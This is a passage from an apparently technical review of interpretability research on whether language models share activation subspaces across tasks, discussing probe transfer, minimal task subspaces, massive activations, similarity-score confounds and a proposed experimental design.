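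The parallelism score measures the geometry more directly. The researcher averages the activations for each condition, pairs each condition in one context with a condition in the other, and takes the difference between the two averages in each pair. The score is the mean cosine of the angles between the four differences, using the pairing that gives the highest mean. It equals 1 if switching context always moves the activation in the same direction.

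Suppose switching context moves the activation for "baf" along one direction and the activation for "teq" along a perpendicular one, so the cosine between the two changes is 0. A classifier trained on both words can separate the contexts by adding the two directions together, but one trained only on "baf" would do no better than chance on "teq". If both words moved along the same direction, a classifier trained on one would also work on the other. In that case the activation is the sum of a word part and a context part, so the context works as a shared coordinate.

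The chance values of both measures depend on the data, and the parallelism score's chance value is above zero because the score uses the best of 24 pairings. Zeng and Wang estimated these values by permuting the activation coordinates separately for each condition, which destroys any direction that the conditions share.

### Inference and the geometry of context

Zeng and Wang tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the switch. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard.

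The representation of context generalised better between words in sessions with inference. These sessions had a cross-condition generalisation score of 0.85, compared with 0.75 in the others, and a parallelism score of 0.50, compared with 0.41. The models represented the words themselves almost perfectly in both groups. The difference in how they represented context was clearest in the later layers.

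This comparison doesn't show that the geometry produced the inference. Larger models inferred the switch more often, and context was easier to decode from their activations. Since Zeng and Wang pooled sessions from all the models, the sessions with and without inference may differ partly in model size. A reusable context coordinate also isn't sufficient for inference, because the cross-condition generalisation score just before each new word appeared was about 0.90 even in sessions without inference, compared with 0.93 in sessions with it.

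Two training experiments addressed the causal question. In one, the models learned to predict responses and rewards in sequences from the same task, with invented words that didn't appear in the later test. The other replaced the language-modelling objective with a penalty for activations that moved in different directions from one condition to another when the context, response or reward changed.

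| | Original models | Trained on task sequences | Trained only on geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the first new word | 45% | 77% | 63% |

Training on sequences also raised the cross-condition generalisation score for context from 0.59 to 0.67 and the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64, although the training objective didn't include geometry. These comparisons start from the same set of models, so model size can't explain the increases. The geometry could still have improved as a by-product of learning the task.

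The geometry-only training is stronger evidence, because it never directly rewarded the model for choosing the correct response. It also worked best in the later layers, where the original differences were largest. Applying the penalty there raised accuracy on the first new word by 21 percentage points, compared with 17 for the middle layers and an uncertain 5 for the early layers.

However, to compute the penalty, the training procedure sorted activations by the true hidden context and the correct response. A model can make the differences between these groups consistent only if its activations distinguish the groups, so the training indirectly taught it to identify the context and the response. This extra information might explain the improvement, whatever the angles between the differences. To test this, an experimenter could train other models with the same labels but reward them for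 representing context along a different direction for each word. If those models inferred the switch equally often, parallel directions would not be the cause.

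## The view that each task has its own small subspace

When Tang and colleagues patched activations using a subspace learned from an unrelated task, the model almost never switched to the other relation's answer. The third view, that each task has its own small subspace, predicts this failure.

### Separate readouts for separate benchmarks

The widest survey supporting this view, *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* (Kim and Lee, 2026), tested 50 models from six architecture families on MMLU, the medical questions in MedQA, and AGIEval, which draws on admission and qualification exams. For each model and benchmark, Kim and Lee found a low-dimensional subspace in which a linear readout separates correct answers from incorrect ones. These subspaces were strongly aligned when two models answered the same benchmark, even if their architectures were unrelated. The alignment score reached 0.87, compared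 with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly orthogonal, although they partly overlapped when the benchmarks required similar skills.

The score is a Gram cosine, which, like CKA, is the cosine of the angle between two tables of inner products. This lets it compare models of different widths. An activation with 2,048 coordinates has no inner product with one that has 4,096, so researchers can't compare the two models' directions. But if both models process the same 3,000 inputs, each model's table of inner products between its activations has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, whatever the model's width. CKA uses whole activations, and one way to adapt it to readout subspaces is to use only each activation's coordinates within the subspace.

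With that construction, high scores within a benchmark would partly reflect the answer key. If two models' readouts both score every correct answer 1 and every incorrect answer −1, their tables are identical and the Gram cosine is 1, however differently the models reached those scores.

The near-orthogonality between benchmarks is more relevant to the third view, but benchmarks differ in format and wording as well as in the skills they test. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) reports that linear probes can distinguish knowledge tasks from reasoning tasks, with scores of 0.78 to 0.81 out of 1 in five models.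 A classifier given only short character sequences from the prompts scored 0.77.

### Finding the smallest subspace that preserves a task

Ablation gives more direct evidence. Kean and Boix-Adsera developed a method that searches for a task's minimal viable subspace, the smallest subspace that preserves performance when the rest of the activation is removed. At a given layer, they:

1. calculated the average activation μ over neutral text unrelated to any of the tasks;
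2. chose a number of dimensions k and a starting set of k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix U;
3. ran the model on prompts for the task, replaced the activation h at every token with μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), and let the later layers run normally;
4. adjusted U by gradient descent to bring the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the intact model;
5. repeated the search for other values of k and tested each subspace on new prompts.

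The third step keeps the variation inside the subspace and replaces everything else with its average. The search uses only the intact model's outputs, not the correct answers. The number of dimensions it finds is an upper bound, because gradient descent may miss a smaller subspace that would also work.

The method selects directions by their effect on the output, whereas Shao and colleagues selected them by variance. This difference matters greatly in Qwen3-8B, where one coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance around μ from layer 6 onwards. The successful subspaces in later layers overlapped with this coordinate no more than expected by chance.

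Kean and Boix-Adsera applied the method to one-step logical arguments, which the model had to label 1 if valid and 2 if invalid. In one invalid argument, the premises are that a desk is pink if it is cool and that the desk is pink, and the conclusion is that it is cool. The task generally needed fewer dimensions at later layers. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and one at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B.

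They then reversed the intervention, removing only the logic subspace and keeping the rest. They tested both interventions on arguments with new content, new phrasings and invented words. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on these three sets was 97–99% in the intact models, 96–99% with only the logic subspace and 50–51% without it, which is chance. Removing the subspace largely preserved accuracy on factual questions, word recall, multiplication and the Stroop test, in which the model must name the ink colour of a colour word. It also hardly changed the models' predictions for ordinary text. When the researchers kept only the logic subspace, accuracy on the other tasks fell to chance or below.

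This is the best evidence for the third view, because removing one or two directions disabled one ability and left most others intact.

### Reasoning, or only its verdict

One direction holds only one number per token, which is very little for a chain of inference but enough to mark an argument as valid or invalid. The intervention also leaves all the earlier layers intact, so they can use thousands of dimensions to work out whether the argument is valid, and the later layers then need only the result. This would explain why the required number of dimensions falls with depth.

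The timing fits this explanation in Qwen. Linear probes could identify valid arguments almost perfectly by layer 21, just before the layer with the two-dimensional subspace, and a straight line could separate valid from invalid arguments within that subspace. The fit is less clear in Gemma, because probes didn't reach near-perfect accuracy until layer 24, three layers after the one-dimensional subspace. When Kean and Boix-Adsera plotted Gemma's activations in a two-dimensional logic subspace, the activations clustered by the form of the argument. Two of the four basic forms are valid and two are invalid, so later layers might still have to convert the form into a judgement of validity.

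At the middle layers, the models are unlikely to have used the subspace simply to produce the labels 1 and 2. Most of the control tasks used the same labels, and the models could still do them after the subspace was removed.

The logic subspace did act as an output channel in the last layer that the researchers tested. They gave the models the same two-option MMLU questions with the labels 1 and 2 or A and B. The choice of labels made almost no difference to the intact models. Removing Qwen's logic subspace at that layer cut accuracy to 0% with the labels 1 and 2, but had no effect with A and B. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 0% suggests that Qwen had stopped producing valid labels. Gemma's accuracy fell in every format, with a smaller contrast between them, so its output channel may be more general.

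These controls separate the verdict from its label, but not from the reasoning that led to it. An experimenter could separate those two by giving the model the premises and asking what follows, instead of asking it to judge a conclusion. If the model could still answer with the logic subspace removed, the subspace would hold only the judgement.

The closest existing test is PrOntoQA, in which the model judges statements that may take several steps to deduce, such as whether Hannah is a "snick" given rules about invented categories. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the logic subspace, and also when they kept only that subspace. The subspace therefore contributes to arguments longer than one step but isn't sufficient for them. This result is also consistent with the verdict explanation, because a verdict on whether something follows would be useful in both tasks.

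### Neurons that serve one kind of task

Larger models show a similar division among individual neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in activation between the two problems by the neuron's estimated effect on the answer.

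The 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for each task overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The ablation test replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative problem. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

These results support separate mechanisms for broad kinds of task, but not a separate mechanism for every task, because mathematics and computer code shared many neurons. The method also can't detect neurons that respond the same way to both problems in a pair. For example, a neuron with equal activations for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, even if the model needs it for every task. Tasks that share few top neurons could therefore still share many others.

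### Whether truth probes transfer

Truth is a useful test case because almost any task has right and wrong answers. If a model represented truth along one direction, a linear probe trained on one task should work on others.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported this kind of transfer in 2023. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) confirms that it didn't come from surface wording. The probes were trained on plain and negated statements about the locations of cities, then tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. They were 96% accurate in one Llama-2 model and 99% in another. A classifier trained on the wording of the same city statements scored 50%.

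Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained linear probes to predict whether models had answered correctly on seven datasets of trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred between three trivia datasets, but not between most other pairs of datasets. The cosine between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines transferred better (r = 0.59). When the researchers forced probes to use few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates. Probes trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it.

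The results disagree partly because Marks and Tegmark's probes predicted whether statements in the prompt were true, while Azizian and colleagues' probes predicted whether the model's own answers were correct. A model may represent that Paris is in France without representing whether it has just made a mistake in a long calculation.

"Orthogonal" also overstates the separation. In Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would show considerable sharing.

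*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that transfer depends on the layer, the difficulty of the task and the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities got negated ones systematically wrong in layers 4 to 10 but right in the middle layers.

Probes could transfer between very different tasks in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. However, a probe trained on statements that counted two cities scored only 0.57 on statements that counted five. A probe trained on the five-city statements themselves scored 0.82.

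Asking the model whether each statement was correct also changed the probes' directions. For simple facts, the directions with and without this question were almost orthogonal, even though the statements were the same. A change of prompt can therefore produce a low cosine even when the task stays the same.

### General and specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that both sides are right, because models have truth directions at many levels of generality. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. These probes did little better than guessing at detecting answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. But one probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them.

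Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on a single dataset miss it. But a probe trained on several datasets together may instead be adding up several task-specific directions. Suppose two tasks have unrelated truth directions u and v. A probe along u + v will work on both tasks, as long as v adds little noise on the first task and u adds little on the second. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets worked about as well as adding up seven separate probes. Only performance on a task left out of training can show that a probe has found something general, and the evidence from such tests is mixed. Probes worked on left-out tasks across Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth, but failed on most of Azizian and colleagues' datasets.

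Ying and colleagues also found a much better predictor of transfer than the ordinary cosine. For two probe directions a and b, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This predictor accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the close fit is not surprising. One of the two probes learned from the test task, and any probe whose scores closely follow that one's will also do well.

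The formula shows why nearly orthogonal probes can give highly correlated scores. Suppose activations have three uncorrelated coordinates, with variance 100 along the first and variance 1 along the other two. The probes (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 0.1. But their scores have a correlation of 100/109, or about 0.92, because both probes give the first coordinate the same weight and almost all the variation in their scores comes from it.

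*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions separating right from wrong answers in ARC, a set of science questions, and in MMLU biology had a cosine below 0.16. Yet choosing biology answers with the ARC direction gave accuracy 20 points higher than using the model's own probabilities. The biology direction gave no improvement, probably because it came from very few examples. The paper's later title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, casts doubt on the size of the ARC direction's gain. Even so, that direction transferred better than the low cosine would suggest.

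### Transfer may need more dimensions than the task

Some probes may fail to transfer because they learn shortcuts in the training data. For instance, if a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can learn to detect length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained probes to predict whether the added word was right. They balanced the data so that a probe could not predict this from the answer alone or the added word alone.

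Small neural-network probes trained only on TriviaQA, using three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, another question-answering dataset, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons, but the conventional probes read a different token, which could also explain the difference. A neural-network probe can also combine the added word with a shortcut such as length, so balancing the data doesn't fully prevent shortcuts. A linear probe can't combine them unless the model has already done so. The strongest linear probes on TriviaQA still transferred, with scores of 0.56 to 0.70.

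The researchers then kept only the leading directions of Gemma-2-2B's TriviaQA activations and retrained the neural-network probe.

| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Not significantly above chance |

With 64 directions, the probe kept 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, but only 56% on PopQA. A subspace that is nearly sufficient for one task can therefore leave out much of what transfers to another. Researchers who choose the number of dimensions by testing only the original task may underestimate how much two tasks share.

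### How separate readouts can follow shared processing

Even perfectly orthogonal readouts don't imply that two tasks use separate machinery throughout the network. Suppose an early layer holds two quantities, a and b, from which a later layer computes

p = a + b and q = a + 2b

One task's answer depends only on p and the other's only on q. In the later layer, the readout directions for the two answers are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are perpendicular, so removing p harms only the first task. In the early layer, the readout directions for the same answers are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If a and b are independent and have equal variance, removing the direction (1, 1) there eliminates all the variation in p and 90% of the variation in q.

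A model could therefore share its text processing across tasks, separate the tasks in the middle layers and bring them together again in an output channel. Kean and Boix-Adsera's results fit this pattern in the middle and final layers. They found selective effects only at certain layers, and suggest that subtracting a core common to several tasks might reveal purely logical subspaces at the other layers.

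The evidence for shared early processing is weaker. Han and colleagues found that only language neurons were common in the early layers, and suggested that these neurons parse the text for later reasoning. But ablating the top language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point. Those neurons may handle details that reasoning rarely depends on, such as verb agreement, and the scoring method may miss the neurons that do the general parsing.

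Transfer is also possible between tasks with separate readouts in later layers. If training on one task improves how the early layers represent a and b, it can improve performance on the other. To find out where tasks separate, researchers could estimate minimal subspaces for several tasks at every layer and measure the angles between them. If the overlap were high in the early layers and fell towards the middle, that would support shared processing followed by separate readouts.

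## The view that sharing reflects the text or the measuring method

On this view, tasks can share activation directions without sharing a mechanism. Regularities in text can produce low-dimensional geometry by themselves, a few very large coordinates can dominate the variance, and similarity scores can reflect similarity among the inputs. For example, high overlap between tasks in the early layers could mean that the tasks share processing, or only that their prompts contain similar text.

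### Directions from word counts alone

Word embeddings, which are older and simpler than language models, give each word one fixed vector based only on how often words appear near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed that these frequencies are enough to produce shapes that researchers had found inside language models, such as the months arranged in a circle.

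Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear together in a short stretch of text, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. The strength of their association is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Karkada and others showed earlier that word embedding models in effect find the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each direction is its entry in the corresponding eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

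Suppose the name of each season appears near itself three times as often as chance predicts, near the adjacent seasons exactly as often, and near the opposite season a third as often. The formula then gives this table:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so two directions are enough. The coordinates are (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn. The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the calculation used only word counts and involved no task.

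The same thing happens with any evenly spaced cycle of words whose association depends only on how far apart they are. The eigenvectors are then sine and cosine waves around the cycle. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the time between them. The variance along the nth pair of waves is then proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ is the distance, in half-cycles, over which the association falls by a factor of about 2.7. With σ = 1 and many words, the first pair accounts for 59% of the variance and the first two pairs together account for 75%.

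These predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in language models. The same theory predicts an open curve for historical years and a rough map for US states.

On this view, two tasks about months, such as naming the next month and naming the season, would share directions simply because both prompts contain the names of months, even if the model used a separate mechanism for each task.

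However, the proofs apply only to word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. Language models adjust their activations to the context. When a prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months' activations became more circular from layer to layer. Word counts may explain the geometry a model starts from, but they don't fully explain how later layers change it.

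### A few coordinates can dominate the measurement

In many transformers, the activations for unrelated words point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced it to one to five "rogue dimensions" in each of four early models. In the last layer of one of them, XLNet, a single coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Because of that coordinate, two otherwise unrelated words would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

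Centring alone does not solve this problem, because rogue dimensions also vary a great deal. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest coordinate from XLNet's last layer, similarities computed from the remaining coordinates explained only 3% of the variance in the original similarities. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the models' predictions, and they varied with punctuation and a word's position in the text. Dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

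Recent work calls the extreme values in newer models massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one or two early layers add huge values to a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first. These values stay almost unchanged in the residual stream through the middle layers, which add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Layers near the end of the network then cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31 of 32.

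In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate in a perceptron's input triggers massive activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, that coordinate was 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2, and the resulting activations can reach about 400. This happened even with random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the text's meaning. Mao and colleagues also found that an approximation Sun and colleagues used to explain the amplification roughly holds in only one of six models.

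A single token with a very large activation can make a whole set of activations look low-dimensional. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that if the large activation has squared length M and the squared lengths of the others sum to R, the strongest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. For example, if one activation in 1,000 is 100 times as long as each of the others, the strongest direction accounts for at least 10,000/10,999 of the total, or about 91%, even if the other 999 activations are spread evenly in all directions.

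Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the perceptron output that produces the first token's massive activation. The entropy of the spectrum, which is low when one direction dominates, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

Leaving out the first token doesn't always stop a single component from holding most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. When they excluded the first token, its share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

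If one direction holds 99.7% of the variance on any text, the top component for translation will also capture about 99.7% of the variance for arithmetic. This would look like nearly perfect sharing, but it would give no information about either task. The same direction can also make a poor fit look good. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few learned directions, on Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

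Massive activations can't explain all the evidence for sharing. Shao and colleagues needed nearly 3,000 components to reach 95% of the variance in Llama-2, but one would have been enough if a single direction had accounted for that much. Kean and Boix-Adsera didn't choose directions by variance.

### Concepts in the low-variance directions

High-variance directions can have very little effect on a model's output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied the last layer of GPT-2 small, where two directions account for 90% of the variance. Replacing the values along both directions with their averages did not worsen the model's performance. Quemy then added small vectors of equal length along different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

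| Direction of the added vector | Average change in predictions (nats) |
|---|---|
| Eight directions with the most variance | 0.12 |
| Eight random directions | 0.56 |
| Eight directions chosen for their effect on predictions | 6.0 |

In the last layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, keeping the 32 directions with the most variance worked about as well as keeping 32 chosen for their effect on the output. But all six models needed 70% to 90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction error, within 5% of normal. About six coordinates in the middle of GPT-2 were enough to read the model's uncertainty about the next token. The number of dimensions a model needs therefore depends on which part of its output the researcher wants to preserve.

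*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Mistral. The 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best linked a middle layer to a late one. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 3%.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, looked for the directions that represent 27 concepts in 17 models. They defined each concept by pairs of words, such as male and female terms or countries and their capitals. To get a vector for each concept, they averaged the difference between the final-layer activations for the two words in each pair. They then ranked all directions by variance and found how far down the ranking each concept vector lay.

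On average, half of a concept vector's squared length was in the directions that held the last 7% of the variance, compared with the last 24% for random vectors. Subtracting one word's activation from another's could produce this pattern artificially, because it cancels whatever the two words have in common. Acharya and colleagues therefore also tested directions from sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which don't rely on subtraction, in some of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. These directions also lay disproportionately in the low-variance tail.

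In the two Llama 3.2 models, however, concept vectors were no further into the tail than random ones, and in OLMoE they were less far into it. For every model, the ranking uses the variance of the final matrix rather than that of the activations, which may give a different ranking. The concepts are also simple contrasts between words, so the result may not hold for a concept such as logical validity.

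Still, together with Quemy's results, it suggests that keeping only the top principal components can overstate sharing, by counting directions common to all text, and also miss it, by discarding concepts that two tasks share. Acharya and colleagues give a similar warning about missing concepts. Lee and Vijayan's search for simple operations on concepts, for example, covered only the top 30 components.

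Principal component analysis is also a poor way to find concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the method did worse than most others at detecting concepts and steering models, and that it generally does worse than simple methods that use labelled examples.

### Similar inputs produce high scores

Similarity scores such as CKA can be high because of similarities among the inputs. Suppose a layer with m neurons multiplies its input by a matrix W of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m. For any two inputs x and y, the average value of (Wx)·(Wy) is x·y. With many neurons, the inner products between the layer's outputs are therefore close to those between the inputs. Two untrained networks with different random weights will both approximately preserve these inner products, so they will receive a high CKA score.

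Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with image-recognition networks. They compared first-layer activations between two networks whose weights they had scrambled with noise, and between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. Their correction finds the multiple α of the inputs' similarity table K₀ that best fits each network's similarity table K, then computes CKA on the remainders, K − αK₀.

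| Networks compared | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two with random weights | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and fine-tuned copy | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, the random networks looked more alike than the related ones. Their remaining score of 0.43 may come partly from the small sample of 20 images, since CKA is biased upwards with few inputs.

The input table can inflate a score even when it fits imperfectly. If two tables each have a cosine of 0.95 with the input table, and their remainders are unrelated, their CKA is 0.95², or about 0.90. The correction would lower it to about zero.

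This correction is harder to apply to text because the researcher has to decide what makes two prompts similar. Shared words are an obvious choice, but prompts that need the same reasoning often share words too, so removing everything that shared words can predict may remove part of the task.

Similarity among inputs also complicates claims that separately trained models converge. When Gröger and colleagues applied their scrambled baseline to 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge only in local neighbourhoods.

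*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relationships and distances. For each model, they connected all the inputs in a single network with the shortest possible total link length, then counted the links that two models shared. This measure covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances. After calibration, the number of shared links still generally rose with model ability. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to match.

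Scrambling the pairs doesn't correct for similar inputs, however, because it removes agreement from every source, including the inputs. Two random networks that process the same images would still score well above the scrambled baseline. This matters when both models process the same prompts, but it is less of a concern when one processes images and the other processes text, since pixels and words have no direct resemblance.

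*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested how well probes that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences transfer between datasets. Accuracy was higher when the datasets had similar sentences, including more words in common. After statistical controls for sentence length, shared words and similar activations, accuracy was still well above chance, so similar text explains only part of the transfer.

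### A statistical origin doesn't rule out a role in transfer

Directions that come from text statistics can still help a model generalise, because the statistics reflect facts about the world. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia counts and recomputed the word embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

The circle remained because many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each word i is most common at some time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year makes the association between two words depend only on tᵢ − tⱼ. The eigenvectors are again waves,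 and their eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the months' co-occurrences changes only 144 entries in the table, which has little effect if there are thousands of seasonal words.

The resulting directions represent the time of year, which a model needs to answer questions about weather, harvests or school holidays. If training on one of these tasks changes how later layers respond to those directions, it could affect the other tasks too. The fourth view is therefore compatible with the view that tasks share concepts, if it claims only that the concepts came from text statistics. The two views conflict only if the model doesn't use the directions.

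Next-token prediction can also produce semantic structure that goes beyond the next word. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) compared models' activations with two possible patterns. In the semantic pattern, contexts with different next words are similar to varying degrees, depending on the properties those words share, such as being small or inanimate. In the other pattern, contexts with different next words are all equally far apart. The paper describes the semantic structure as transient, so a fully trained model may not keep all of it.

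This defence doesn't apply to massive activations, which are nearly the same whatever the text and so, like any constant signal, can't explain transfer. Sun and colleagues compare them to extra weights because they are always available to later layers, but also found that models trained with a different design can predict text equally well without them.

### Changing the task and the text separately

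Most comparisons between tasks change the task and the text together, so either could explain the result. A two-by-two test would vary them separately. Changing the task without changing the words is difficult, but one way is to begin every prompt with a key, such as "A: is it alive? B: is it bigger than a car?", followed by a letter that selects the question and a noun. The researcher swaps the letters in the key in half of the prompts. Across the set, both tasks then use the same questions, letters and nouns equally often, and the answers to both are yes or no. To change the text without changing the task, the researcher can translate the prompts, use a new layout and replace "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false".

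For each version, the researcher estimates the subspace that the model needs to give its answers and measures the overlap between versions. Choosing the directions with the most variance would not work, because activations for the same nouns will vary in similar directions under any of the views. If neither the task nor the text changes, every view predicts high overlap, so two halves of the same set of prompts provide the upper reference point. The views differ in the remaining three cells:

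| Explanation of sharing | New task, same text | Same task, new text | New task, new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common machinery | High | High | High |
| Shared concepts | High if the tasks use the same concepts | High | High if the tasks use the same concepts |
| A separate subspace for each task | Low | High | Low |
| Regularities in the text | High | Low | Low |
| Measuring method | High | High | High |

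The test can't distinguish common machinery from a measuring artefact, since both predict high overlap everywhere. To tell them apart, the researcher would need to repeat the measurement without the dominant directions and compare the resulting overlap with the overlap on unrelated text. The measured overlap is also likely to be somewhere between high and low. If it drops more when the text changes than when the task changes, the text explains more of the sharing.

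Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, used related controls on the task and the text, but compared different models rather than different tasks in one model. They measured how closely the distances between sentences matched across 16 models. The average correlation was 0.48 for varied sentences and 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical structure, so differences in structure probably account for some of the similarity between models.

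For prompts that posed the same task in different words, the correlation was 0.52. Only the wording or framing varied within each group, so this doesn't show that the models treat different tasks similarly. Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the agreement between models, though, because changes to logical scope, such as which part of a sentence a "not" applies to, reduced it more than changes to syntax did, even though most of the words stayed the same.

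Within single models, evidence is mixed on whether a subspace stays the same when the task is the same but the text is new. The function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues compared changed direction with the prompt format, as expected if sharing reflects the text. Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace still worked on reworded arguments, which supports a separate subspace for each task. But their control tasks used different text from the logic task, so they did not test different tasks on the same text. They could do this by showing the model the same arguments and asking whether each one mentions a colour. If the model could still answer after they removed the logic subspace, the wording of the arguments would not explain why removing it destroys judgements of validity.

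## Whether changing a subspace shows that the model uses it

Most of the evidence for the first three views comes from experiments that change a subspace and observe the output. These experiments show that the output can depend on the subspace in the altered run, but it is harder to show that the model relies on the subspace in an unaltered run.

### Necessity and sufficiency

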